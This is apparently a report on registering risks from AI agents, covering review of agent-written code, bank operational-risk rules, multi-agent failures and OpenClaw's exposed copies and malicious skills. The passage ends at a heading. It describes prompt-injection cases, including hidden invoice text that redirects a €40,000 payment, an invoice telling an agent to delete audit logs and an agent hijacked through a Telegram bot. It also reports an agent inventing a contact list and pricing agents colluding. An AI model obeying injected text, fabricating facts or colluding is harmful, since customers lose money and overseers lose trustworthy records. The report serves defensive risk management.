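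In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, where a small team built an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months. Agents wrote all of it, including the tests. The agents copied patterns already in the code, even poor ones, and the code drifted. Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down fixed principles and had agents look for departures from them. People could review changes but didn't have to. The fixed principles are a good safeguard because they come from engineers rather than from the agents' own code, although agents wrote much of the software that enforces the team's rules. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent such a codebase will stay over the years.

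**The agent's explanation can anchor reviewers.** The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently, and having more time doesn't remove the effect. The company could have reviewers read the code and note what it does before they see the explanation.

Anchoring has some indirect support. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and increased the number of minor problems they found, but did not increase the number of serious ones or save time. The study doesn't test the pattern directly, because a review is different from the author's own explanation.

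Carlucci and colleagues also dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. The remaining four are somewhat more credible because the method ruled out some candidates.

### Do people still review the code properly?

The evidence that reviewers are overloaded is fairly strong. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56 per cent found it harder than before to keep up with reviews, and 22 per cent found it easier. The survey also asked how often particular problems now occurred:

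| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer is less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The written description lacks needed context | 20% | 47% |

In the last two rows, written descriptions have improved while authors seem to understand their changes less well. This combination is worrying because a clear explanation is no longer good evidence that a person has thought the change through. One interviewee said every change now needs the scrutiny given to an intern's work.

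These are people's impressions, and only 9 per cent of those invited responded. Developers who struggle with reviews may also have been keener to answer.

Using AI to review code may not relieve the overload, because it can find more bugs and still leave a person with too many changes to approve. In the survey, developers who used AI for reviews had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded developers are more likely to use it. Yet 78 per cent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. After the company introduced automated reviews, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. Anthropic sells this tool, and the figure doesn't measure how many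 faults the reviews missed.

It is harder to establish whether reviewers also become less careful with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public GitHub projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's experience. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell over the first half of the year, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

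Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. The drop in comments is also limited evidence of habituation, because reviewers usually have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose, even if people read just as closely.

Other studies of public projects have mixed results. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of messages over AI-generated code than over code written by people, which doesn't suggest that they approved it automatically. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes received no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Public projects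 may differ from an AI developer's internal work, where the public documents describe human review as the normal rule.

### Two register rows

Carlucci and colleagues suggest measurements that could show whether safeguards still work, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and how much code agents produce relative to reviewers' capacity. The rows below apply these measurements to correlated drift and the model upgrade. The thresholds and owners are illustrative.

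| Field | Correlated drift | Model upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A harmful change passes permissions, monitoring and review because all three have become weaker | A new model makes harmful changes that safeguards set for the old model miss |
| Main causes | Pressure to work faster; more code for the same reviewers; nobody looks at all the safeguards together | Staff get the model before anyone has retested monitoring and review |
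| Likelihood | Unknown | Unknown |
| Indicator | Agent-written changes per reviewer; share of test faults that reviewers find; exceptions older than 90 days | Days in use before the retest is complete |
| Act when | Two of the three worsen in one quarter | The figure is above zero |
| Response | Remove old exceptions; add reviewers or slow the agents; rotate reviewers | Limit the new model to the old model's tasks and permissions, or pause it |
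| Owner | Chief technology officer | Executive who approves internal use, with authority to pause it |

The drift row needs a senior owner because no single team can see the whole problem. The head of monitoring may know that alerts have fallen without knowing that reviewers have twice as much code to read. Yu and colleagues' suggestions include rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by the same person.

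The register's upgrade row would be different for the kitchenware shop, which rents its model. An upgrade that the supplier imposes is an ecosystem cause, and the shop may only be able to retest quickly or suspend the agent. An AI developer chooses when its own staff get a new model, so for the developer the cause is organisational.

Some of these figures could help an attacker if the company published them in full. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing totals or redacted versions and giving an auditor the details in confidence.

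### Would FMEA or HAZOP have found the same patterns?

Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside because it lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) also defines FMEA as a bottom-up analysis of component failures. But the component can be a step in a job, as it was when hospital teams applied FMEA to antibiotic use.

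If a team defines the function of code review as "a person judges the change independently", approval without independent judgement is an obvious failure mode, and reading the agent's explanation first is a plausible cause. If the team defines the function of monitoring as "detect unusual behaviour by the model now in use", it can also identify the problem with model upgrades.

FMEA is less suited to the other two patterns. It would give each loosened rule its own row with a minor effect, and the team could easily miss that one pressure had loosened them all. When agent-written code becomes the baseline, the agents' output shapes their later input, and an FMEA row doesn't capture that loop because it runs only from cause to effect. The objection therefore seems right for about half of the findings. A company that already uses FMEA could keep it and have someone check across the rows every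 quarter for recurring causes.

Carlucci and colleagues' case against HAZOP is weaker. They say it needs clear stages with a known intention, but their own FRAM model divides the work into six functions with defined outputs. Applying HAZOP's guide word "late" to the risk score leads directly to one failure, in which the score arrives after the reviewer has decided. They also say that HAZOP doesn't suit situations in which someone works against the system, but they acknowledge that FRAM has the same limit. They didn't run FMEA or HAZOP for comparison, so they support their choice of FRAM only with argument.

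### The limits of an analysis from public documents

FRAM is meant to model how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues could only model the work described in documents. *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward* (Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues, 2022) used the method to compare written rules with daily practice. An AI developer could do the same by watching how its engineers review code when they are busy. The generic model may also make individual companies look better organised than they are. If one developer's documents name an owner for a task, the combined model includes an owner, even if the other developers' documents don't.

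The study doesn't estimate likelihoods or rank its findings. There are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate, and Carlucci and colleagues argue that estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they are. This is a good reason to leave the likelihood fields above as "unknown" and rely on indicators until the company has its own data.

Carlucci and colleagues call their results one defensible application of each method, since another team might have drawn different boundaries and found different hazards. A language model suggested some of the FRAM patterns and generated about 250 STPA scenarios, which another instance of the model grouped into about 30 types. People checked the output, but they may not have noticed what the model left out. The *FRAM Handbook* (2018) advises beginners to work with an experienced user.

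FRAM also assumes that technology behaves predictably and that everyone involved does their best. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the first assumption because a coding agent's work varies about as much as a person's. They kept the second, so none of the four patterns requires an agent or employee to deliberately work against the safeguards. A developer that considers such behaviour possible needs a separate analysis that assumes an adversary, and shouldn't treat good figures in the drift row as evidence that this risk is low.

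## How a bank separates causes, events and impacts

If permissions, monitoring and code review all weaken at an AI developer, three teams may each record a problem even though only one harmful change got through. Banks have the same difficulty when a loss has several causes, and bank supervisors have detailed rules for recording such losses.

### The Basel definition and its seven event types

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, which governs how much capital banks hold against operational losses, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as exposure to fines, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

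Failures of processes and people are mostly organisational sources of risk, and failures of systems are mostly technical. External events are the closest match for ecosystem sources, but the match is loose because the category includes fraudsters and floods, which are neither suppliers nor shared infrastructure. Supplier risks also fall partly under processes, because the committee lists outsourcing and vendor disputes under process management. Agents make processes and systems harder to separate. For example, the kitchenware shop's retry rule is a procedure that a clerk might once have followed, but it is also part of the software.

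Supervisors can ask a bank to sort its past losses into seven event types. The examples here are illustrative.

| Event type | Example with an agent |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An employee has the agent pay a company that the employee secretly owns |
| External fraud | A stranger's false invoice gets the agent to pay the stranger |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An agent that screens job applicants discriminates against some of them |
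| Clients, products and business practices | An agent tells one customer another customer's balance |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood destroys the computers that run the agent |
| Business disruption and system failures | An outage stops all payments for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | The agent pays an invoice twice |

The Basel list starts from what happened to the money, so the shop's double refund fits easily into its last type, which covers failed transaction processing. The refund fitted poorly into Microsoft's list and Singapore's ARC register because both start from what goes wrong in the agent.

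### One payment with four causes

Suppose a European bank offers its business customers an agent that pays their suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the customer's orders and pays from the customer's account. One customer, a furniture importer, owes a factory €40,000. A fraudster sends a copy of the factory's invoice with hidden text giving a new account number, and the agent pays the fraudster.

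| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Technical causes | The model treats the hidden text as an instruction; the payment software accepts an account number that isn't on the customer's approved list |
| Organisational cause | The head of business payments stopped asking customers to confirm new account numbers, because they complained about delays |
| Ecosystem cause | An outside service that converts invoices to plain text passes on hidden words without marking them |
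| Event | The agent pays €40,000 to an account the customer did not approve |
| Impacts | The bank repays the customer; the factory ships late; the supervisor asks for an explanation; some customers leave |

An operational-risk register would list the unauthorised payment as the risk and prompt injection as one of its causes. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives rules for separating causes, events and impacts when agents are involved. Under these rules, an incident can have any number of causes but only one primary event, and the bank should record every material impact.

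Prompt injection and a wrong payment don't always occur together. The agent could also pay the wrong account because it misread a digit, and hidden text could make it reveal data instead of paying anyone. If the register contains only "prompt injection", the misread digit has no row. A check against the customer's approved list would stop the wrong payment whether hidden text or a misread digit caused it. Politano's main argument is that this structure lets a bank design safeguards against the failure itself and not just against one trigger. The post has no data on whether such registers work better, but the example supports the argument for payments.

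Causes and events are not fully separate, because a bank may have to know the cause before it can name the event. Under the Basel types, the false invoice is external fraud and the misread digit belongs under execution, delivery and process management, even though both can send the same €40,000 to the same wrong account. Politano's rules likewise class a payment that exceeds the agent's authority as "unauthorized execution" if an attacker redirected the agent and as "autonomous policy violation" if nobody did. A bank may need weeks to find out which it was, so it should be able to classify an incident provisionally and change the classification later.

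### Counting a loss once

The bank repays the importer €40,000 and spends €8,000 on lawyers and outside investigators, then recovers €10,000 from the fraudster's account. Under the Basel rules, the gross loss is €48,000 and the net loss is €38,000. The loss excludes the €15,000 cost of a new account check, because the rules don't count improvements made afterwards. It also excludes the harm from customers leaving, because that harm is reputational.

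Now suppose the bank has ten such payments in a year, with an average net loss of €30,000. The missing account check contributed to all ten, hidden text to six, and the conversion service to five. If three teams enter these causes as separate risks and each claims the full loss, the register shows

(10 + 6 + 5) × €30,000 = €630,000,

but the bank has lost only €300,000.

The same mistake leads people to overestimate how much safeguards can save. On its own, a perfect account check would save €300,000 a year, and a perfect filter for hidden text would save €180,000. Together they would save only €300,000, because the check already stops everything the filter would. A manager who added the two figures might pay for a filter that saves nothing further on payments.

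If the habit spreads from the register to the bank's loss records, it can affect the bank's capital requirement. For banks above a certain size, the Basel formula uses a *loss component* equal to 15 times the average annual loss over ten years. The extra €330,000 raises that average by €33,000 and the loss component by €495,000. That increase is tiny for a bank large enough to use the formula, but counting every loss this way would more than double the component. National supervisors can, however, exclude past losses from the capital calculation.

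The Basel Committee tells banks to group losses with a common trigger or root cause into one event. This matters for agents because they can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If a faulty update makes an agent overpay fifty suppliers by €1,000 each, every overpayment is below the €20,000 minimum for the loss records, but the bank must record them because together they count as one event of €50,000.

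Deciding what counts as a common root cause is harder. Frauds by ten unrelated people have ten triggers, but all ten depend on the missing account check. Grouping them by that weakness would leave the total at €300,000 but turn ten events a year into one. The committee requires each bank to have a clear written policy on grouping. For agents, it seems sensible to group events by trigger and link them to the shared weakness, so that the register shows both how often fraudsters succeed and which repair would stop them.

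### Why security teams register techniques

EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026) lists indirect prompt injection as a risk, which Politano advises against. Security specialists from European banks and insurers wrote the paper for the European Financial Services Round Table. The paper's other five risks are unauthorised tool use, weaknesses in suppliers' components, loss of human oversight, memory that reinforces past decisions, and market instability caused by many agents reacting alike.

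Registering techniques helps engineers decide what to build. The EFR pairs each risk with a control objective and example safeguards. For prompt injection, these include removing hidden text from documents, checking the agent's plan before it acts, and restricting what it can save to memory. An engineer who sees only "unauthorised payment" might install the account check and leave the agent open to every other use of prompt injection. In one of the EFR's examples, an invoice contains instructions for an agent to delete audit logs. In another, a competitor hides text on a website to distort an insurer's market analysis. The account check wouldn't help in either case because neither involves a payment.

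A list of techniques is also useful before anyone has lost money. The EFR acknowledges that the likelihood and impact of agents' risks are still hard to assess, but a bank doesn't need to estimate either to know that its agent reads invoices from strangers.

The EFR's risks overlap, however. In its example of unauthorised tool use, someone manipulates a customer service agent into sending a large transfer through its refund tool. If the manipulation came from text in an email, the incident would also be indirect prompt injection. The overlap does no harm in a list of things to guard against, but it would distort a total of losses.

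Sorting by technique can also hide a useful safeguard. The EFR recommends *idempotency keys*, which are unique labels on payment orders. If the shop's agent resent a refund order with the same key, a payment company that supports such keys would recognise the repeat and pay only once. But the EFR lists them under unauthorised tool use, where a team worried about double refunds might never look.

A bank can keep a list of attack techniques alongside its list of events if it assigns financial losses only to the events. The security team maintains the list of techniques and links each one to the events it could cause. When a new form of prompt injection appears, the team follows the links to see which payments, records and customer data it threatens, without adding another €300,000 loss to the register.

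### Who owns each entry

Banks divide this work among *three lines of defence*, which the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) describes in detail. Applied to the importer's bank, the division looks like this:

| Line | Who | Work on the unauthorised-payment row |
|---|---|---|
| First | Business payments, including the engineers who maintain the agent | Finds the causes, installs and assesses safeguards, reports the residual risk |
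| Second | An independent operational-risk team | Forms its own view of the risk, challenges the ratings, sets common terms and methods |
| Third | Internal audit | Checks that the other two lines work and that the risk team really is independent |

The head of business payments owns the event, because that person can bring back the customer confirmations, lower the payment limit or suspend the service. The lead engineer can own the task of adding the missing account check. The risk team should not own either, since it would then be judging its own work. It should instead question the business's judgments, for example by asking why wrong payments are rated as rare when nobody compares new account numbers with the factories' records.

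Politano's blog post divides the work differently. Engineering and security own the technical causes, business lines own the events, and senior management and the board set the limits. This is a useful way to assign repairs, but it includes no independent risk team or audit. It also leaves nobody responsible for organisational causes, such as the decision to stop asking customers for confirmation, which an engineer can't reverse.

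Banks also rely on *dual control*, in which two people must act together to complete a sensitive task. An agent that both accepts a new account number and sends money to it removes this protection. Adding a second agent to approve the payment may not restore the protection in practice if both agents run on the same model. A safer second check would come from the customer, or from software that compares account numbers without interpreting text.

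The Basel Committee lets small banks achieve independence by separating duties and having someone else review the work. The kitchenware shop could do the same by having its bookkeeper question the refund figures that the head of customer service reports.

### When the bank buys the agent

If the bank buys the payment agent from a software company, the head of business payments still owns the event, and the row should name the supplier as the party that can repair the model or the payment software. Under the Basel guidelines, the board and senior management remain responsible for understanding the risks of outsourcing. The bank has to examine the supplier before signing, agree who is responsible for what, monitor the supplier's finances and performance, and have a workable plan in case the service fails.

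The EFR adds that these checks should cover agents even when the contract doesn't mention them. Suppliers can add an agent to software the bank already uses, or update a model in a way that weakens existing safeguards. A contract could require notice of both, giving the bank time to repeat its tests.

Buying an agent can also make the loss records misleading. If the supplier compensates the importer directly, the Basel rules do not count that money as the bank's loss. If the bank pays first, the supplier's later reimbursement reduces the net loss when it arrives. A supplier that pays for every mistake could leave the bank with a nearly empty loss record while customers regularly wait for their money. The bank should still log these incidents, because the committee's guidelines mention near misses as a normal part of event data, and an incident that cost only the supplier money is at least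 as informative as a near miss.

### What supervisors asked for in 2025 and 2026

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has issued guidelines on AI risk. They hold financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services even if a third party develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

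In a draft published in November 2025, MAS asked institutions to find out where they use AI, keep an accurate inventory, and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, according to Fintech News Singapore. Reliance is helpful to add to a payment agent's row in the register. An agent that handles 5 per cent of payments might make as few mistakes as one that handles 95 per cent, but the bank could replace only the first with staff at short notice.

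The final guidelines followed on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from 7 October 2028. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. Banks that already run agents would be unwise to wait for that guidance.

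More specific help came in March 2026, when MAS announced a risk management toolkit developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit covers agents as well as older kinds of AI. According to Fintech News Singapore, a separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, covers how a bank authorises an agent's actions, when a person steps in, and what the bank records about important decisions. Such records would help the importer's bank decide whether it had suffered a fraud or a processing error.

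When customers use their own agents, a bank may also be unable to tell which event to record. Without a common protocol for checking an agent's identity and authority, a bank that receives the correct password may not know whether the customer, the customer's agent or a thief ordered a payment. MAS plans such a protocol, called "know your agent". In November 2026, MAS chief Chia Der Jiun warned people not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*).

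The EFR makes similar requests but concentrates on security. It wants financial institutions to sort agents by autonomy and importance, give each one its own identity and only the access it needs, require approval for high-impact actions, and keep a full record of tool calls. The paper is a non-binding proposal on which the EFR sought its members' views.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) legally requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness but not AI for detecting financial fraud. An agent that helps decide who gets a loan could well count as high-risk, while one that only pays invoices normally would not.

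The duty applies to the *provider*, which is the bank if it builds a credit-scoring agent for its own use and usually the supplier if the bank buys one. The provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- evaluate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add what monitoring reveals after release;
- adopt measures that reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level;
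- test the system before release against measures defined in advance;
- keep the process documented and up to date throughout the system's life.

A bank can combine this work with the risk procedures it already has under other EU law.

Article 9 does not yet apply to credit scoring. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Banks welcomed the delay, but their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

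Even a well-kept register of operational losses would not be enough for Article 9. If a credit-scoring agent approves a borrower who can't repay, the Basel rules exclude the default from the operational loss data when the bank already counts it in its credit-risk calculation. If the agent refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank loses only a possible profit and records nothing, unless the applicant sues or a supervisor imposes a fine. The loss data could therefore miss both mistakes, even though Article 9 covers the harm from an unfair refusal. The bank needs an impact field for harm to applicants, filled in even when the bank loses no money, with a measure such as the share of creditworthy applicants refused in each group.

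## Hazards between organisations: an Australian report and the OpenClaw plugins

A bank that buys an agent can enforce a contract with its supplier, but it has no such power over a customer's agent or the unknown author of a plugin that one of its staff installs. In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute examine failures that arise between agents, including agents from different organisations, and identify who could act on each failure.

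### From risk factor to consequence

Suppose the kitchenware shop lets an agent buy stock on a wholesale marketplace, where suppliers' agents take the orders. The shop's agent orders 100 units, meaning 100 pans. The supplier's agent counts a case of 12 pans as one unit. At £10 a pan, the shop expects to pay £1,000 and gets a bill for £12,000.

Reid and colleagues describe such events as a causal chain. The *risk factor* is that the two firms use the same word differently. The *failure mode* is that their agents agree an order the shop did not intend, and the *consequence* is the bill and 1,100 surplus pans. Four kinds of measure act on the chain:

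- **Prevention** removes the risk factor or stops it from producing the failure. The marketplace could define "unit" for everyone.
- **Recovery** detects a failure under way and limits the consequence. The shop could have a right to cancel within 24 hours.
- **Foundational** measures, such as agent identities and shared logs, support the other measures. Without a record of the messages, the shop can't show what its agent ordered.
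- **Assurance** tests whether prevention and recovery work. The shop could place a small trial order and try to cancel it.

The chain is most useful when a cause lies outside the shop's control. The shop can't change a supplier's vocabulary, but it can limit the size of an order. Reid and colleagues list possible safeguards and leave each organisation to weigh the cost against the harm.

### Few companies connect their agents

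Reid and colleagues also consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent suppliers. As of mid-2026, companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Most were either internal assistants, whose work people or software could check, or tightly limited customer-facing agents. Where several agents handled one query, the first usually passed the whole conversation to the next, which left little room for misunderstanding.

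There were exceptions, such as coding agents that start helpers to work on parts of a task, and staff's personal assistants, which can interact through shared documents and calendars. But Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company deliberately link different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They thank only ten people for advice on industry practice, so they could have missed some unusual systems. Still, if connected agents are this rare, most evidence about how they fail has to come from simulations, demonstrations and older kinds of software.

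A company can also become part of a multi-agent system without building one. The shop estimated that a customer's reminder leads to a second payment order in 0.1 per cent of refunds. That estimate assumes that people write the reminders. A customer's agent assigned to chase a refund might send one every hour, and the shop could not easily tell that an agent was sending them.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a less governed setting by choosing to operate there. Their own warning about customers' agents suggests this is only partly true. The shop chose to have a public mailbox but may never have considered that software would write to it.

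### One organisation governs every agent

The framework has three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues describe several kinds of failure that can occur in this tier, in addition to those in their 2025 report.

In *shared-understanding drift*, agents treat one another's output as fact until their common records no longer match reality. This happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with "Mailing-List" and "93" in its name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

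Two safeguards are to record who created each shared file and on what evidence, and to check important facts regularly against an outside source. Using models from different suppliers helps against shared blind spots, but the village already had such a mix and the drift still happened.

In a *confused deputy* failure, an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent complies. If the shop splits refunds among five agents, the one that reads email can't pay anybody, but it could still tell the payment agent that a claim has been approved. Developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. The shop's software should therefore check its own record of approvals before every payment, and each agent should pass on only the permissions that the next step needs.

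The shop can apply all of these safeguards because it controls all five agents, but it may still depend on outsiders. Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model supplier as jointly deploying one agent, so a failure in this tier can have an ecosystem cause, such as a model update that the supplier imposes.

### Several organisations share agreed rules

In the second tier, organisations put their agents into a shared environment under common rules. The participants may agree these rules among themselves, or a marketplace operator may set them.

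An *unsanctioned transaction* is a deal that an agent makes without its organisation's authority. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, someone corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer can't simply undo the deal, because the seller is another company and may already have shipped the servers.

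The buyer can make its agent check the limit again before committing, and can require a person to approve large purchases. Only the marketplace operator can give every participant common definitions and a cooling-off period. The operator can also make both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes binding. In the shop's case, a confirmation showing the total number of pans would have exposed the mistake.

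In *algorithmic collusion*, sellers' pricing agents can settle on high prices without exchanging messages, because each agent observes that competitors match its price cuts but also follow its price rises. Language model agents have done this in simulations. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of real petrol stations in Germany that used older pricing software. Margins rose by about 36 per cent where two or three stations competed.

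A risk register can easily miss collusion, because the seller that deploys the agent usually gains from it while customers pay more, so the seller has little reason to look for it. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that the shared agreement should make monitoring compulsory and that the marketplace operator should watch prices across all sellers. In their example, the marketplace automatically suspends agents whose prices rise together. That seems too quick if price patterns are the only evidence, since prices also rise together when the cost of steel goes up.

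### Nobody governs the whole

In the third tier, agents meet on the open internet without common rules. An agent can end up there without its owner intending it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's Telegram bot, a channel its owner had not approved. Software that restricts the agent to a fixed list of permitted connections would help prevent this.

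When agents rely on public infrastructure, *malicious content can spread through a shared tool*. An attacker could alter a popular tool so that its answers contain instructions as well as data. Some agents would act on the instructions, and others would pass them along in summaries. Within hours, the instructions could affect dozens of companies that have never dealt with one another. The tool's publisher could sign its releases, and the operator of the tool directory could vet tools and withdraw bad ones. A company that deploys an agent can only treat every answer as untrusted and limit what the agent may do next.

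In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many. If a reputation system counts endorsements, an agent with four identities can use three of them to endorse the fourth. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. A large number of agents may therefore represent few independent opinions. This doesn't prove an attack, because a person may openly run many agents.

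The remedy is to tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. Technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Until one does, a company can ignore endorsement counts and cap the value of any deal with an unknown agent.

Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate in this tier. A company can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, or give it more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The shop should restrict its refund agent, because exploring the internet wouldn't help it handle refunds.

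### How four governance practices weaken

Reid and colleagues examine four practices across the tiers. *Attribution* establishes which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for it. *Authorisation* ensures that each agent acts with somebody's permission. *Oversight* lets people see what agents are doing and intervene, and *evaluation* tests whether the system is fit for its purpose.

| Practice | One organisation | Shared rules | No common rules |
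|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Records may be scattered, but the organisation can join them | Each organisation's records stop at its own boundary | An agent can return under a new identity |
| Authorisation | The organisation can check every step and shut down every agent | It can't reverse a deal or recall data by itself | Nobody can shut down copies of an agent everywhere |
| Oversight | Agents can produce more than people can review | No participant sees the whole pattern | Agents' messages may drift into forms that people can't read |
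| Evaluation | The organisation can test all its agents together | It can't inspect the others' agents, so it needs joint tests | Unknown agents may hide abilities, and test results go out of date |

If both agents in the pan order belonged to the shop, a developer investigating the order could compare their logs. On the marketplace, the supplier holds its own agent's log, and either company could change its own records. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature stops the supplier from later giving a different account, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

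Some entries in the last column are predictions. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents building or capturing their own infrastructure on a large scale, and they place self-copying agents at the limit of what a deploying company can address. The shop doesn't need a register row for these predictions. Its more immediate problem is that staff can install plugins written by strangers.

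### OpenClaw in numbers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to services such as email and calendars. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it. It spread rapidly in the last week of January 2026, when its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. Users extend it with plugins called *skills*, many of which come from a public marketplace, ClawHub.

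**Exposed instances.** According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a scan on 31 January found 21,639 copies of OpenClaw that anyone on the internet could reach, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required an access token, so a stranger could find the control page but not necessarily use it. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported a total of more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, which doesn't show how many were reachable on any one day.

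CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) uses Censys data to put the number of reachable copies at 63,070 on 31 March. The post describes this as a sharp fall from a peak in February, although the figure is almost three times the first count. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of copies were reachable at the end of January 2026 and at the end of March.

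Sources disagree on who was responsible for the exposure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere unless the user restricted it, which would make the maintainers largely responsible. Censys writes that OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own computer by default, and that the documentation recommended a secure tunnel for remote use. The Censys account is more detailed, and Tenable, a security company, also reports that many users had misconfigured their copies. If Censys is right, most of the exposure came from users' choices.

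The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12 per cent, were malicious. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that later counts reached 824 and then 1,184, and links the malicious skills to a campaign called ClawHavoc, which came to light in February. One account had published 354 of them. Publishing on ClawHub was easy because it required only a week-old GitHub account.

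The most detailed figures come from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. ClawHub's automated review had judged 206 of them (0.3 per cent) malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The 0.3 per cent is not evidence of a fall from the earlier 12 per cent, because by then the maintainers were scanning skills and blocking malicious ones, and Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common such skills are.

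"Malicious" also doesn't always mean that a skill attacks the person who installs it. One of the 206 is a browser tool that openly promotes getting past websites' checks for bots. "Suspicious" is weaker still, and covers honest skills with wide permissions or poor documentation. One example is a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which could also take commands through channels it didn't properly disclose.

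Socket, a software security company, counted 255 advisories on OpenClaw's security page. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, a page from the tracker Radical Notion, lists 401 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Neither count has a date, and the two probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. A high count also partly reflects researchers' attention, since Socket notes that reports can multiply once researchers start reviewing a project systematically.

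According to Radical Notion, 11 of the 401 flaws have a public method of attack, and none is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers may still have used some of them, but these figures suggest that a deploying company should worry at least as much about what its staff install as about the total number of flaws.

### How a description becomes a supply-chain hazard

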